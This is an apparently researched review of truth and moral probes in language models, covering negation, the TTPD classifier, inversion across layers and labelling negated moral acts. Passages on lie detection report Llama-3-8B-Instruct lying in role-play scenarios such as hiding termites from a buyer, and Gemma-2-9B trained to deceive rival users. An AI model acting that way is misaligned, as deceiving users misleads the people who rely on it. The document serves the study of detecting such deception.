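Logistic regression gives more weight to directions with little scatter, so whether a logistic probe inverts depends roughly on how the lengths of t_G and t_P compare, each relative to the scatter along it. A short t_P can still invert the probe if the hidden states otherwise vary little along it.

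We can check this against Vicidomini's measurements on Qwen2.5-1.5B. He computed one truth direction from affirmative statements and another from negated ones. By the equation, these are proportional to t_G + t_P and t_G − t_P, so the cosine of the angle between them has the same sign as |t_G|² − |t_P|². In the layer where his affirmative probe inverted, the cosine was −0.415, so t_P was longer than t_G, by a factor of about 1.6 if the two are perpendicular. The general direction still separated true from false negated statements in that layer, with an AUROC of 0.954.

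Vicidomini also took the differences between the hidden states of paired true and false sentences, mixed both polarities without labeling them, and found the direction along which the differences were largest. That direction had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G, as expected if t_P is longer than t_G.

### A classifier built on the general direction

If the trouble comes from mixing the two directions, a classifier should do better with t_G alone. Bürger and colleagues built one called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), which they train in four steps on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements:

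1. Fit t_G and t_P, and keep t_G.
2. Train a logistic classifier to tell affirmative statements from negated ones, which gives a third direction for polarity itself.
3. Reduce each hidden state to two numbers, its projections onto t_G and onto the polarity direction.
4. Train a logistic classifier on those two numbers to predict whether the statement is true.

The second number allows affirmative and negated statements to have different cut-offs between true and false. Bürger and colleagues compared TTPD with three other probes, all trained on the same kind of balanced data. They tested the probes on topics missing from the training data and on replies that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave in role-play. In one scenario, an estate agent with a sales target has to answer a buyer's question about a house with hidden termites. The table gives accuracies in percent, with the standard deviation over repeated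 training runs.

| Classifier | New topics | Role-play replies |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9 ± 0.2 | 93.8 ± 1.5 |
| Difference of means, with a fitted cut-off | 92.2 ± 0.4 | 90.5 ± 1.5 |
| Logistic regression | 94.6 ± 0.7 | 79 ± 8 |
| Contrast-Consistent Search | 84.8 ± 6.4 | 73 ± 12 |

Ordinary logistic regression does as well as TTPD on new topics. Balanced training data removes most of the problem, because t_P cancels out of the difference of means and leaves 2t_G. TTPD's advantage over a difference-of-means probe must therefore come mainly from its adjustable cut-off.

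The role-play result is based on 104 replies, 49 lies and 55 honest answers, that Bürger sorted by hand after setting aside the ambiguous ones. TTPD's accuracy was 59% on 18 ambiguous lies. The model also nearly always lied when it had an incentive to, so a classifier might detect the incentive instead of the lie. Bürger and colleagues found only six honest replies to prompts with an incentive to lie. TTPD classified 82% of them correctly on average, which is encouraging but very little evidence.

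Most of TTPD's remaining errors in role-play came from where the cut-off was set. Lies and honest replies separated almost perfectly along t_G, with an AUROC of about 1.00, compared with about 0.86 along the logistic probe's direction. The cut-off also caused errors on plain statements about cities, where TTPD called about 200 false statements true despite an AUROC of 1.0.

### From core claim to verdict across the layers

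Bürger and colleagues examined one layer of each model. Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the plain statements about cities, then tested each one on the negated statements at the same layer. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on held-out plain statements. Their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10 and recovered in the middle layers.

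They also measured how much of the truth-related variance each of the two directions explains.

| Layer | Share explained by t_P | Share explained by t_G | Sign of the gap on negated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.1 | negative |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | near zero |
| 16 | falling | larger than t_P's | positive |

The last column follows from the derivation. If the two directions are perpendicular, each one's share of the variance is proportional to its squared length. At layer 7, t_P is then nearly twice as long as t_G, close to the first row of the invented example, so the probe should invert there and work by layer 16. The measured AUROCs follow this pattern, although the two directions together explain only about half of the truth-related variance at layer 7.

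The near-tie at layer 12 may also explain two earlier results. At that layer of the closely related Llama-3-8B, Bürger and colleagues found that the affirmative direction failed to separate true negated statements from false ones, as a gap near zero would predict. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* used a layer at about the same depth in Llama-3.1-8B and counted four of six topics as transferring. When t_G and t_P are about equally long, small differences between topics can determine whether an AUROC falls above or below 0.5.

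Poulis and colleagues conclude that the early probes capture surface features such as sentence polarity, and that the model has not yet computed whether the statement is true. But polarity alone cannot explain the inversion, because a probe that detected only polarity would have an AUROC of 0.5 on negated statements, not one near 0. The early layers of this model seem to represent the truth of the claim without "not" more strongly than the truth of the whole statement, and the balance shifts as later layers take "not" into account.

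They interpret the pair of directions that Bürger and colleagues described as a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of how it represents truth. The crossover probably occurs at different depths in different models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it occurs at layer 12 of 32, but Vicidomini's inverted direction came from layer 14 of a 28-layer model. He had chosen that layer using only affirmative statements.

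Poulis and colleagues also ran their tests on three other models: Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2b-it and Gemma-2-9b-it. In all four models, probes transferred well among plain statements, negated statements and pairs of statements joined by "and". They report the shares for t_P and t_G only for the 8B Llama model, so the evidence for the explanation of the recovery is strongest for that model. All four models have about 9 billion parameters or fewer.

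No single layer is right for every kind of truth. Probes became accurate much later in the network for harder statements, such as "37 + 15 = 52" or "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by a list of five, than for facts about cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for one trained on the longer lists. Performance dropped when lists grew from two cities to three. With two, the model can check both facts without counting, so Poulis and colleagues suspect that the difficulty is keeping count.

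### Asking the model to judge the statement

In all these tests the model read only a statement. Poulis and colleagues also put the question "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, and trained new probes on the hidden state at the final colon. For plain, negated and joined statements, the new probes' directions were almost perpendicular to those of the old probes at many layers. Probes trained with different wordings of the question had similar directions.

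When Poulis and colleagues applied probes trained without the question to prompts that contained it, the probes lost much of their AUROC at some layers. Probes trained and tested with the question sometimes transferred better than those trained and tested without it. At layer 25, adding the question raised the average AUROC on the three simple factual tasks from 0.96 to 1.0 for a probe trained on sums with one operation. For sums with two operations, transfer was weak without the question and reached an AUROC of 0.96 with it. In the Gemma models, mainly the probes trained on the counting tasks improved.

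Control prompts suggest that the improvement needs both a request for a judgment and a point in the text where the model is about to give it. Removing "Answer:" brought the directions back close to those from plain statements, so the question alone was not enough. Keeping "Answer:" but replacing the question with "Green table running bright." or "Read the following sentence." moved the directions less, and transfer looked much as it had without any instruction. Replacing the colon with a full stop made little difference.

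Two probes can have nearly perpendicular directions and still classify the same statements as true. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared probes in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, where hidden states have 8,192 numbers but vary mostly along fewer than 100 directions. The ordinary cosine between two probes explained 56% of the variation in how well one performed on the other's data. A cosine that gave more weight to the directions in which hidden states vary more explained 98%.

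### Is the general direction general?

Bürger and colleagues could separate t_G from t_P only because their data contained both polarities. Any other feature that stays constant in the training data could hide a further direction in the same way, so what looks like one general direction could be a sum of many narrower ones. Suppose all the training statements are in English, and the hidden states contain another term, v · q · t_Q, where q is +1 for English and −1 for French. With q fixed at +1, no fitting method can separate t_G from t_Q, and the fitted "general" direction is t_G + t_Q. On French statements, the same derivation applies with t_Q in place of t_P, and the probe inverts if t_Q is the longer vector.

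There is evidence that models represent such products even without an obvious use for them, which makes this worry more serious. When features are coded as ±1, the product of two features is their exclusive or, up to a change of sign. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, put "Alice:" before half of a set of statements about cities and "Bob:" before the rest. In Llama-2-13B, a linear probe could then detect the exclusive or of "begins with Alice" and "contains not" almost perfectly. He found the same for every pair of features he tried.

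Some of these products are weaker than the features that make them up. If all were equally strong, a truth probe would fall to chance whenever any constant feature of its training data changed, but Marks found that a probe trained on statements beginning with "Alice:" worked on those beginning with "Bob:". The hidden states also varied much less along the exclusive-or direction for "Alice" and "not" than along the direction for either feature alone. Transfer from plain to negated statements, however, was poor. The product of truth and negation may be unusually strong because it is the truth value of the claim without "not", which is useful to represent before processing the negation.

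One can test t_G by crossing truth with one new feature at a time, as Bürger and colleagues did with negation, and measuring the length of the product direction at each layer. Some of their results come close to this. TTPD, trained only on English, was a few percentage points less accurate on German, so the product of truth and language cannot be very strong there. It also classified "larger than" and "smaller than" statements with 98% and 99% accuracy. Chat format is a harder change. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that a truth probe trained on such bare factual statements can perform poorly on text in that format.

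Even a direction that passes every such test might be a sum of narrower features that happens to work everywhere, and the model might not use it. Ying and colleagues tested for use by shifting the activity of an 8B Llama model along different truth directions as it compared right and wrong answers to 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of statement increased the model's preference for the right answer by an average of 0.05 in log probability, while a direction trained on all kinds together reduced it by 0.07. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be combinations of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output. But these effects are small, and the general direction's training data included cases of the model giving in to a user's opinion, which may have made the direction work poorly on factual questions.

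*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) crosses truth with the user's role instead of negation, and finds the opposite order of layers, with the probe working at earlier layers and inverting by the last. Each prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who is either an ally or a rival asks for it. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. The correct answer is then the product of the true bit and the user's role, just as the core claim is the product of verdict and polarity. A probe for the true bit, trained only on prompts from allies, reached an AUROC of 1.000 on prompts from rivals at earlier layers but fell to 0.006 by the final layer. A probe trained on both roles scored 1.000 at the final layer, though it had about twice as many training examples. Both probes may have been reading a copy of the bit from the prompt.

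With negation, the probe inverts at early layers and recovers at later ones, as the verdict becomes stronger relative to the core claim. In this game, the probe works at early layers and inverts at late ones, where the answer the model is about to give outweighs the truth. Moving the probe to a later layer can therefore fix one inversion and cause another.

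## How does a model work out a negated or doubly negated meaning?

Whether a probe inverts on negated sentences depends on how the model has processed "not" by the layer and token where the probe reads. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence that a single fixed direction can track this processing. The researchers looked for a direction that separates positive from negative words in GPT2-small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI. They used five methods to fit directions to the hidden states at the adjective in template film reviews ("I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it"). One method needed only 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives, without labels.

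They then scored words in negated contexts, such as "doubt" in "Don't doubt it" and "fail" in "You never fail". These words scored as negative after the first layer but usually scored as positive by layer 10. Between 78% and 100% of the 27 examples flipped in this way, depending on the method. A direction found from single adjectives can respond to context in later layers, so a probe trained on isolated words will not necessarily fail on negation.

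The flip is possible because "don't" comes before "doubt". These models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at a word cannot reflect a "not" that comes after it. The hidden states at later tokens can, and sentiment does collect there. When Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction from a larger model's hidden states, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. Removing it only at commas caused nearly half of that loss. They did not work out how GPT2-small flips the sentiment of a negated word.

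### From "not" to an answer

*The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (2024) recounts that older language models' predictions hardly changed when a sentence was negated, even though researchers could detect traces of the negation in the hidden states of the surrounding words. In *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), Zhou, Zhou and colleagues found a similar mismatch in newer models and traced its cause.

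They wrote 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Each pair has two candidate answers, here "frog" and "dog", and a model is correct if it scores the right answer higher. The table shows the percent accuracy of six open models with about 7 billion parameters each.

| Model | Affirmative prompts | Negated prompts | Negated prompts, later attention restricted |
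|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 64.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 65.9 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 68.7 |

The word "not" shifted the balance between the two answers in the right direction in 95% to 98% of pairs, but often too weakly to change the answer. As a result, the models scored about the same on negated prompts as they would have by guessing (50%).

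The last column shows what happened when Zhou and colleagues restricted attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. From a chosen layer onwards, they let each token draw only on itself and a marker at the start of the prompt. Accuracy rose by 8 to 21 percentage points, so attention in the later layers had been pushing the models towards answers like "frog" that are merely associated with "amphibian". These gains are somewhat inflated because the starting layer for each model was the one that worked best on the same prompts.

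In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the computation runs roughly as follows:

1. By layer 4, the hidden state at the end of the negated phrase ("amphibian") shows almost perfectly whether "not" came before it.
2. Around layer 14, attention carries information about the negated phrase to the end of the prompt. Disabling attention there made accuracy on negated prompts drop sharply.
3. Around layer 17, other attention heads promote the affirmative answer. Disabling these raised accuracy.
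4. Between about layers 17 and 25, the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, raise the scores of particular answers. For operating systems that are not open source, one component promotes "Windows".

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model builds a representation of "not gas" or only suppresses "gas". They converted the output of the middle attention layers into the words it promotes, and found "solid" for "not gas" and "America" for "not in Asia". In over 80% of prompts, another language model judged that at least one promoted word was related to the negated phrase. In over 30%, the output also suppressed words related to the original concept. They conclude that the model does both, but that building a new representation plays the larger part. The criterion was generous, though, because one related word among the top ten in any of nine layers was enough.

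### Why adding "not" is not enough

At the negated phrase, "not" seems to act roughly like a vector added to the hidden state, and this vector is similar across phrases. But Zhou and colleagues point out that simple addition cannot explain how models get the right answers. "Not" can apply to any concept, so on its own it doesn't make any particular answer more likely, and adding its contribution to that of "amphibian" would still give frogs as the answer.

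The same argument explains a truth probe's inversion. Suppose that negating a sentence did nothing except add a vector d to its hidden state h. A probe with weights w would then give the negated sentence the score

w · (h + d) = w · h + w · d

Since w · d is the same for every sentence, the probe would rank the negated sentences in the same order as their affirmative versions, but every label would be reversed. The probe would therefore invert, as the probes of Poulis and colleagues did in layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

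The later layers also match, since the general truth direction overtook the polarity-sensitive one close to the layer where Zhou and colleagues found that attention matters most. A probe at layers 4 to 10 probably reads too early, when the model has encoded "not" but has not yet combined it with the claim. However, one experiment used complete statements and an instruction-tuned model, while the other used unfinished prompts and the base version. Nobody has traced both effects on the same sentences.

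A probe might also read activations from too late a layer, after the attention heads around layer 17 have restored the affirmative answer. This risk applies mainly to prompts that call for an answer, since a finished statement has no answer to restore at its full stop. Poulis and colleagues still found good transfer to simple factual statements, including negated ones, at layer 25.

### Suppression and a favourite alternative

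In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". Their benchmark of 105,048 examples covers facts, logical reasoning and images. When a model answered the original question correctly, they checked whether it gave the same answer to the negated one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did so 71% of the time and Gemma 3-27B 37%. Recent commercial models also did this often (52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5). The open models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident of it, although knowing the answer should make it easier to avoid.

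Yoon and colleagues studied how models succeed by looking at cases in which Gemma 3-12B did change its answer. They swapped parts of the attention output between the two versions of a question and measured the effect on the answer. Almost no information passed directly from "not" to the final token of the prompt. The information went first to words like "the capital of", mainly in layers 8 to 11, and then to the final token in layers 22 to 25.

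At the final token, adding "not" changed the hidden state in much the same way whatever the question. At layer 22, the change for a typical example had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the average change. Subtracting the average change restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases, so this shared change does affect the output. But it cannot specify the new answer by itself, because it is nearly the same across questions.

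Later components turn this general signal into an answer. Some attention heads attend less to "Spain", which weakens recall of "Madrid", and others attend more to the words that specify the kind of answer needed. Certain neurons then promote a particular answer of that kind, such as "Paris". These neurons promote similar candidates even when the original answer differs, so the model can fail when the answer they promote most is the one it should avoid.

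When the model fails, the same mechanism operates, but more weakly. When the model succeeded, one attention head gave 36% of its attention to the words that identify the answer in ordinary questions and 9% in negated ones. When it failed, the share fell only from 38% to 17%. Doubling the changes that "not" produced in the selected neurons reduced the rate of repeated answers in the failed cases from 100% to 59%. Yoon and colleagues also trained the model to make larger corrections when it was more confident, which raised the rate of changed answers on five benchmarks outside the training data from 47% to 85%.

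Their account differs from that of Zhou and colleagues, who describe the model as building the meaning of "not Y". An answer like "America" for "not in Asia" could come from a representation of that meaning, or it could just be the model's usual alternative to Asia. The two studies also used different models and prompts, so the disagreement remains open. Both leave a gap for truth probes, because they studied prompts that need a replacement answer. To judge "Paris is not in Japan", a model doesn't need a replacement for Japan. It only has to reverse its judgment of "Paris is in Japan", and neither study shows which components do that.

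### One negation direction in several languages

A direction for "not" can also control what a model writes. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) found this direction by averaging the difference between the hidden states of negated sentences and their affirmative versions, over 150 pairs each in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. While a model translated a new sentence, they added a multiple of the direction to its hidden states to insert a negation, or subtracted it to remove one. They counted an attempt as a success only if it reversed the polarity of the translation and kept the rest of its content.

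For English sentences in six open models, adding the direction inserted a negation in 87% to 99% of cases, and subtracting it removed one in 77% to 95%. Random directions typically did nothing. The English direction also worked across the four languages, inserting a negation in 48% to 100% of cases and removing one in 77% to 99%. Within each model, the directions from different languages had cosine similarities between 0.48 and 0.82.

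The direction represents more than the word "not". In 44 cases, the models translated a negated Chinese sentence using an English antonym or a prefix, as in "unwilling", and subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 68% of them. Using sparse autoencoders, which split a hidden state into a few active components, Nguyen and colleagues also found single features that control negation in a similar way. One such feature, at layer 4 of Gemma-3-4B, responds to negation words themselves. Another, at layer 13 of Llama-3.1-8B, responds to other words in a negated context.

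These results are compatible with the argument against simple addition, because later layers can still combine the added vector with the rest of the sentence. Translation may not require this step, since a translator can carry "not" into another language without working out whether the sentence is true. So the experiment shows that models have a usable marker of polarity, which is only one of the two things a model needs to judge the sentence.

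### Why two negations make a sharper test

A probe that scores well on both affirmative and negated sentences might have found the verdict, or it might have found a quantity that reverses whenever a sentence contains any negation. The two match on sentences with no more than one negation but differ on sentences with two. In strict logic two negations cancel, so "It is not true that she did not harm him" means that she harmed him.

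The table gives the labels that four idealised moral probes would assign. One labels the core claim, with all negations removed. Another reverses that label once if "not" appears anywhere. A third labels only the inner clause and ignores "It is not true that".

| Sentence | Core claim | Any "not" | Inner clause | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She harmed him | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| She did not harm him | wrong | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |
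| It is not true that she harmed him | wrong | acceptable | wrong | acceptable |
| It is not true that she did not harm him | wrong | acceptable | acceptable | wrong |

The core-claim probe gets the last sentence right, but only by accident, and it fails on both sentences with one negation. The any-"not" probe gets all three simpler sentences right but fails on the last. A double negation is therefore most informative when tested alongside its singly negated versions.

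On factual sentences, an ideal core-claim probe would have an AUROC of 0 with one negation and 1 with two, and an ideal any-"not" probe would have the reverse. Only a probe that tracks the verdict would score 1 on both. Bürger and colleagues fitted their general truth direction to affirmative and singly negated statements. The any-"not" quantity and the verdict are identical on those statements, so the direction's high AUROC there doesn't show which of the two it tracks.

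The mechanism studies suggest how the answer might change with depth. If each "not" only adds a vector in the early layers, two of them shift every sentence by the same amount, and a probe trained on affirmative sentences should invert on single negations but work on double ones. If a later layer marks words only as "in a negated context", the probe could instead work on single negations and invert on double ones. The steering results give a slight reason to expect trouble with double negation. Nguyen and colleagues added at least twice the average difference between negated and affirmative sentences and got negated translations, so doubling the direction evidently does not cancel the negation. But this is not a test of double negation, because steering pushes hidden states outside their usual range and two real negations sit at different places in a sentence.

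### "Not not bad"

In ordinary language, two negations do not always cancel. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) notes that "not not x" need not mean x, and links this to litotes, a form of understatement such as "Not bad!". To model this, Hermann, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2013), in *"Not not bad" is not "bad"*, divide a word's vector into a domain part, for the kind of thing the word describes, and a value part. "Blue" and "red" share the domain of colour but differ in value. In their model, negation leaves the domain unchanged and multiplies the value by −μ, where μ is between 0 and 1.

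Suppose "bad" has the value −1 and μ is 0.5. "Not bad" is then 0.5, which is milder than "good" at 1. Negating again gives −0.25, so "not not bad" is negative but much closer to neutral than "bad". *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017) reports that, in human ratings, words with similar sentiment can form negated phrases with very different sentiment. This suggests that no single μ would fit them all.

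Hermann and colleagues also proved that one family of models could not represent this kind of negation. In those models each word has a vector v for its meaning and a matrix M for its effect on other words. With some simplifications, combining words a and b gives

v = M_a v_b + M_b v_a and M = M_a + M_b

The matrix for "not", M_not, must be nonzero to reverse the value of the next word. But a negated adjective should affect other words just as the plain adjective does (a car that is not blue is still a car). Adding M_not to the adjective's matrix, M_a, must therefore leave M_a unchanged (M_not + M_a = M_a), which contradicts the first requirement because it is possible only if M_not is zero. Under the same addition rule, a doubly negated word keeps two copies of M_not instead of returning to its original state. The proposed remedy gives each word a weight that controls how far its effect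 spreads, and sets that weight to zero for "not".

The proof leaves out the non-linear steps that current language models use, so it does not show that those models must fail. Weakening still matters for scoring a probe, because the AUROC among doubly negated sentences can be 1 even when their scores shrink towards the middle, as long as they keep the right order. For moral sentences, a smaller score may be correct, because a phrase like "not unkind" may express a weaker judgment than "kind".

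### What has been tested

No published study appears to report separate scores for a truth probe or a moral probe on doubly negated sentences. The tests in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* and those by Poulis and colleagues, for example, cover only single negation.

The nearest experiment is by Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*. They used Contrast-Consistent Search, which needs no truth labels, on pairs of harmful and safe statements in 16 models. One dataset has 625 pairs in which the two statements differ by a "not", which appears about equally often on the harmful and the safe side. They added "Yes" or "No" after each statement, so some items are a negated claim followed by a "No" meant to reject it. A consistent probe should score a safe statement with "Yes" about the same as its harmful opposite with "No".

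In the larger models, replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" as a control changed the two consistency measures by 0.27 and 0.32 on average, compared with 0.03 and 0.07 for rephrasing the pairs. The probes were therefore sensitive to "not", but a probe that reacted to the word wherever it appeared would be too. The measures also pool all four combinations of statement and reply, so they don't show separate results for the doubly negated items. Those items are also ambiguous in English, because "No" after "She did not harm him" can just as easily mean that she didn't harm him as that she did.

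*Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* (2025) provides some evidence from models' outputs. It tests whether a model recognises when a later sentence can refer back to something. "She owns a car. It is red" is fine, but "She doesn't own a car. It is red" is odd, and a second negation should make the reference possible again. Three models did not reliably prefer the doubly negated context to the singly negated one, and two versions of Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite preference. One possible explanation the paper considers is that doubly negated sentences are rarer and more complex. Adding "in fact" made the models prefer double negation even to the plain affirmative, which suggests that familiar word combinations strongly affect the results.

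Older sentiment classifiers made the cruder mistake of counting "not" and "bad" as separate signs of negative sentiment. *M2Lens* (2021) describes one that did this with phrases like "not … bad", although the sentences were slightly positive. *Computational Approaches to the Detection of Lesser-Known Rhetorical Figures* (2024) reports the same kind of error for "he is not too bad". A moral probe that added up the scores of "not" and "harm" would make the same mistake, but it would still label "It is not true that she did not harm him" correctly.

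## Do moral probes understand "did not harm"?

Negating a false factual statement makes it true, so the correct labels for negated statements follow from the labels of the originals. This rule doesn't work for moral sentences, because an act that isn't wrong isn't necessarily good. For example, nearly everyone on Earth did not harm a given child today, and although they did nothing wrong in this respect, hardly any of them deserve credit for it. We therefore need to determine the correct label for "did not harm" before we can test whether a moral probe handles it correctly.

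### How "not" changes a moral label

A common scheme in ethics sorts acts into required, forbidden and optional. Negation swaps the first two categories, because refraining from a forbidden act is required and refraining from a required act is forbidden. Refraining from an optional act is also optional, so negation leaves that category unchanged.

Suppose a dataset has only two labels, "acceptable" and "wrong". Required and optional acts then share the label "acceptable". The rule that "not" reverses the label works for wrong acts, because refraining from them is acceptable, but not always for acceptable ones. Feeding one's child and giving a stranger a birthday present are both acceptable, but only the first is wrong to leave undone, so the label "acceptable" doesn't determine the label of the negated sentence.

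*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) deals with the same asymmetry. It audits how models answer prompts such as "They should..." and "They should not..." about 14 ethical scenarios. Anyone who agrees that people should do something has to disagree that they should not do it, but a person who rejects "They should not" may think that the act is merely permitted. The audit therefore treats a rejection of "They should not" as a sign that the model does not prohibit the act, and uses the rate of these rejections only as an upper bound on how often the model endorses it.

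Ignoring the asymmetry can make a good probe look bad. Suppose a test set contains the negations of 100 wrong acts and 100 acceptable ones, and half of the acceptable acts are optional. If the makers of the set flip every label, they will label 50 blameless omissions "wrong". A perfect probe would score those 50 as high as the omissions of wrong acts, so its AUROC would be 0.75 instead of 1. If 80 of the acceptable acts were optional, its AUROC would be 0.6, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The wrong labels would also distort the result for a probe that ignored "not". With 50 optional acts, its AUROC would be 0 with the flipped labels and 0.17 with the correct ones.

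English also has many ways to negate an act without "not". The table compares the labels a careful reader might give with those produced by reversing the label at every "not", "prevent" or "fail".

| Sentence | Label by reversal | Label by a careful reader |
|---|---|---|
| She harmed him | wrong | wrong |
| She did not harm him | acceptable | neutral |
| She helped him | acceptable | good |
| She did not help him | wrong | wrong if she owed him help and could give it, otherwise neutral |
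| She prevented harm to him | acceptable | good |
| She failed to prevent harm to him | wrong | wrong if she could have prevented it, otherwise neutral |
| She failed to harm him | acceptable | wrong, because it suggests that she tried |

"Did not harm", "prevented harm" and "failed to harm" can all describe a woman's conduct toward a man who ends up unhurt, but they deserve three different labels because they differ in what she did or tried to do. Models may blur that distinction. Liga and colleagues located the attention heads that change a model's answer to a moral question, then tested them on phrases in which something good or bad happens to a person but nobody's conduct is at issue. When the prompt did not contain the word "morally", the heads accounted for as large a share of the effect on these phrases as on phrases that judge conduct by standards such as prudence or etiquette. A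 moral probe might likewise track what happened to the man instead of what the woman did. It would then rate "She failed to harm him" too favorably, and it would rate "She failed to prevent harm to him" too harshly when she had no chance to step in.

In "Harming him was not wrong", "not" negates the judgment rather than the act, so the correct label depends on what the probe is supposed to score. The sentence describes the same wrong act as "Harming him was wrong", so a probe for acts should score the two alike. A probe for claims should put them at opposite ends of its scale, because most people would reject the first claim and accept the second. For claims, the simple rule of flipping the label mostly works again, since denying an unacceptable claim is usually acceptable.

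### Labels from human ratings

Logic alone cannot supply the labels for negated acts, so people have to rate the sentences. Researchers could adapt a procedure from Liga and colleagues, who did not design it for negation. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in a moral standard, in another standard such as etiquette, or in how good a thing or situation is. Five annotators rated 242 of the pairs without knowing which kind they were reading.

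For each pair, they answered up to four questions:

1. Which version is better?
2. How much worse is the other one?
3. Does the phrase judge anyone's action, choice or work at all?
4. If so, how far is the difference a matter of each of five standards (moral, prudential, etiquette, aesthetic and evidential), from 0 to 3?

A pair stayed in the set only if at least four annotators chose the intended better version and at least four identified the intended kind of standard. A moral pair also needed a median moral rating of at least 2. The researchers fixed these rules before collecting any ratings. They kept 80 of the 89 pairs they had written as moral, so about a tenth of the pairs that had looked clearly moral to them failed. Negated sentences would probably fail more often, because their labels depend on duties and abilities that a short sentence leaves out.

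The comparison in the first question is especially useful for negation. People may disagree about whether "She did not harm him" is good, neutral or acceptable, but they will agree that it is better than "She harmed him". Researchers can score a probe by counting how often it ranks two sentences in the same order as people do. This score works like an AUROC but does not require sorting every sentence into one of two classes. The third question would identify sentences like "She did not harm him" when readers see no conduct to judge.

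### A moral direction from single verbs

Negation was already a problem for one of the earliest moral probes, MoralDirection, which Schramowski and colleagues published in 2022. They inserted verbs with good or bad connotations into ten question templates, such as "Should I [verb]?". They used a sentence-embedding model to turn each question into a single vector, then averaged the ten vectors for each verb. Finally, they used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these averages varied most.

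If e_i is the average vector for verb i, and ē is the mean over all verbs, the method looks for the vector v of length 1 that maximises

Σ (v · (e_i − ē))²

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, with "help" at (2, 1), "thank" at (2, −1), "kill" at (−2, 1) and "steal" at (−2, −1). The sum of squares is 16 for the first number and 4 for the second, so v is (1, 0). Projecting the verbs onto v and dividing by 2 gives "help" and "thank" a score of 1 and the other two verbs a score of −1. The method uses no moral labels for individual verbs. It works if the value judgment is the largest difference between the questions.

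The templates kept the sentence structure fixed, so "not" could not vary independently of the verb. As with a truth probe trained on affirmative sentences, the procedure could not separate the value of the verb from that of the whole sentence.

Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2023), applied the method to Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English and German. They used one multilingual model, XLM-R, and a separate model for each language, all with 110 to 125 million parameters. When they averaged the vectors of all the tokens, most scores did not match human ratings, and the correlation for XLM-R in English was −0.30. After they trained the models further to produce useful sentence vectors, the correlations rose to between 0.74 and 0.86 across models and languages.

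Those correlations come from short statements about actions, similar to the phrases used to define the direction. In longer material from film subtitles, Hämmerl and colleagues found that the scores depended too heavily on individual words, and they list negation among the repeated failures. Their analysis was exploratory and based on reading sentence pairs with very different scores, so we can't tell from it how often the method mishandled "not" or whether its scores were inverted.

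The researchers' handling of a psychological survey, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, is the clearest sign of trouble. They expected the models to misread negation, so they removed "not" or "never" from two items and reversed the sign of the scores by hand. For example, they replaced "It can never be right to kill a human being" with "It can be right to kill a human being" and multiplied the score by −1. They did much the same with two items that contained "a lack of". The changes made the results more coherent, but only because the researchers had done the negation themselves.

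This solved only part of the problem, because the models also gave low scores to statements without negation that most people would endorse, such as one saying that hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person could do. Hämmerl and colleagues replaced "worst" with "best" and flipped the sign of the score again. The low score is reasonable for a probe that rates acts, since the sentence describes cruelty, but wrong for one that rates claims, as the questionnaire requires. Because MoralDirection learned from acts, some of these errors would remain even if it handled "not" perfectly.

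### A model trained to judge

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, is a useful comparison from the same period. It is a language model with 11 billion parameters trained to output moral judgments, so its training, unlike a probe's, could change how the model processed a sentence. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi was trained on 1.7 million judgments from crowdworkers and matches their labels on 92.8% of held-out examples. In one published example with a negation, Delphi responds to "We should not pay women and men equally" with "No, we should".

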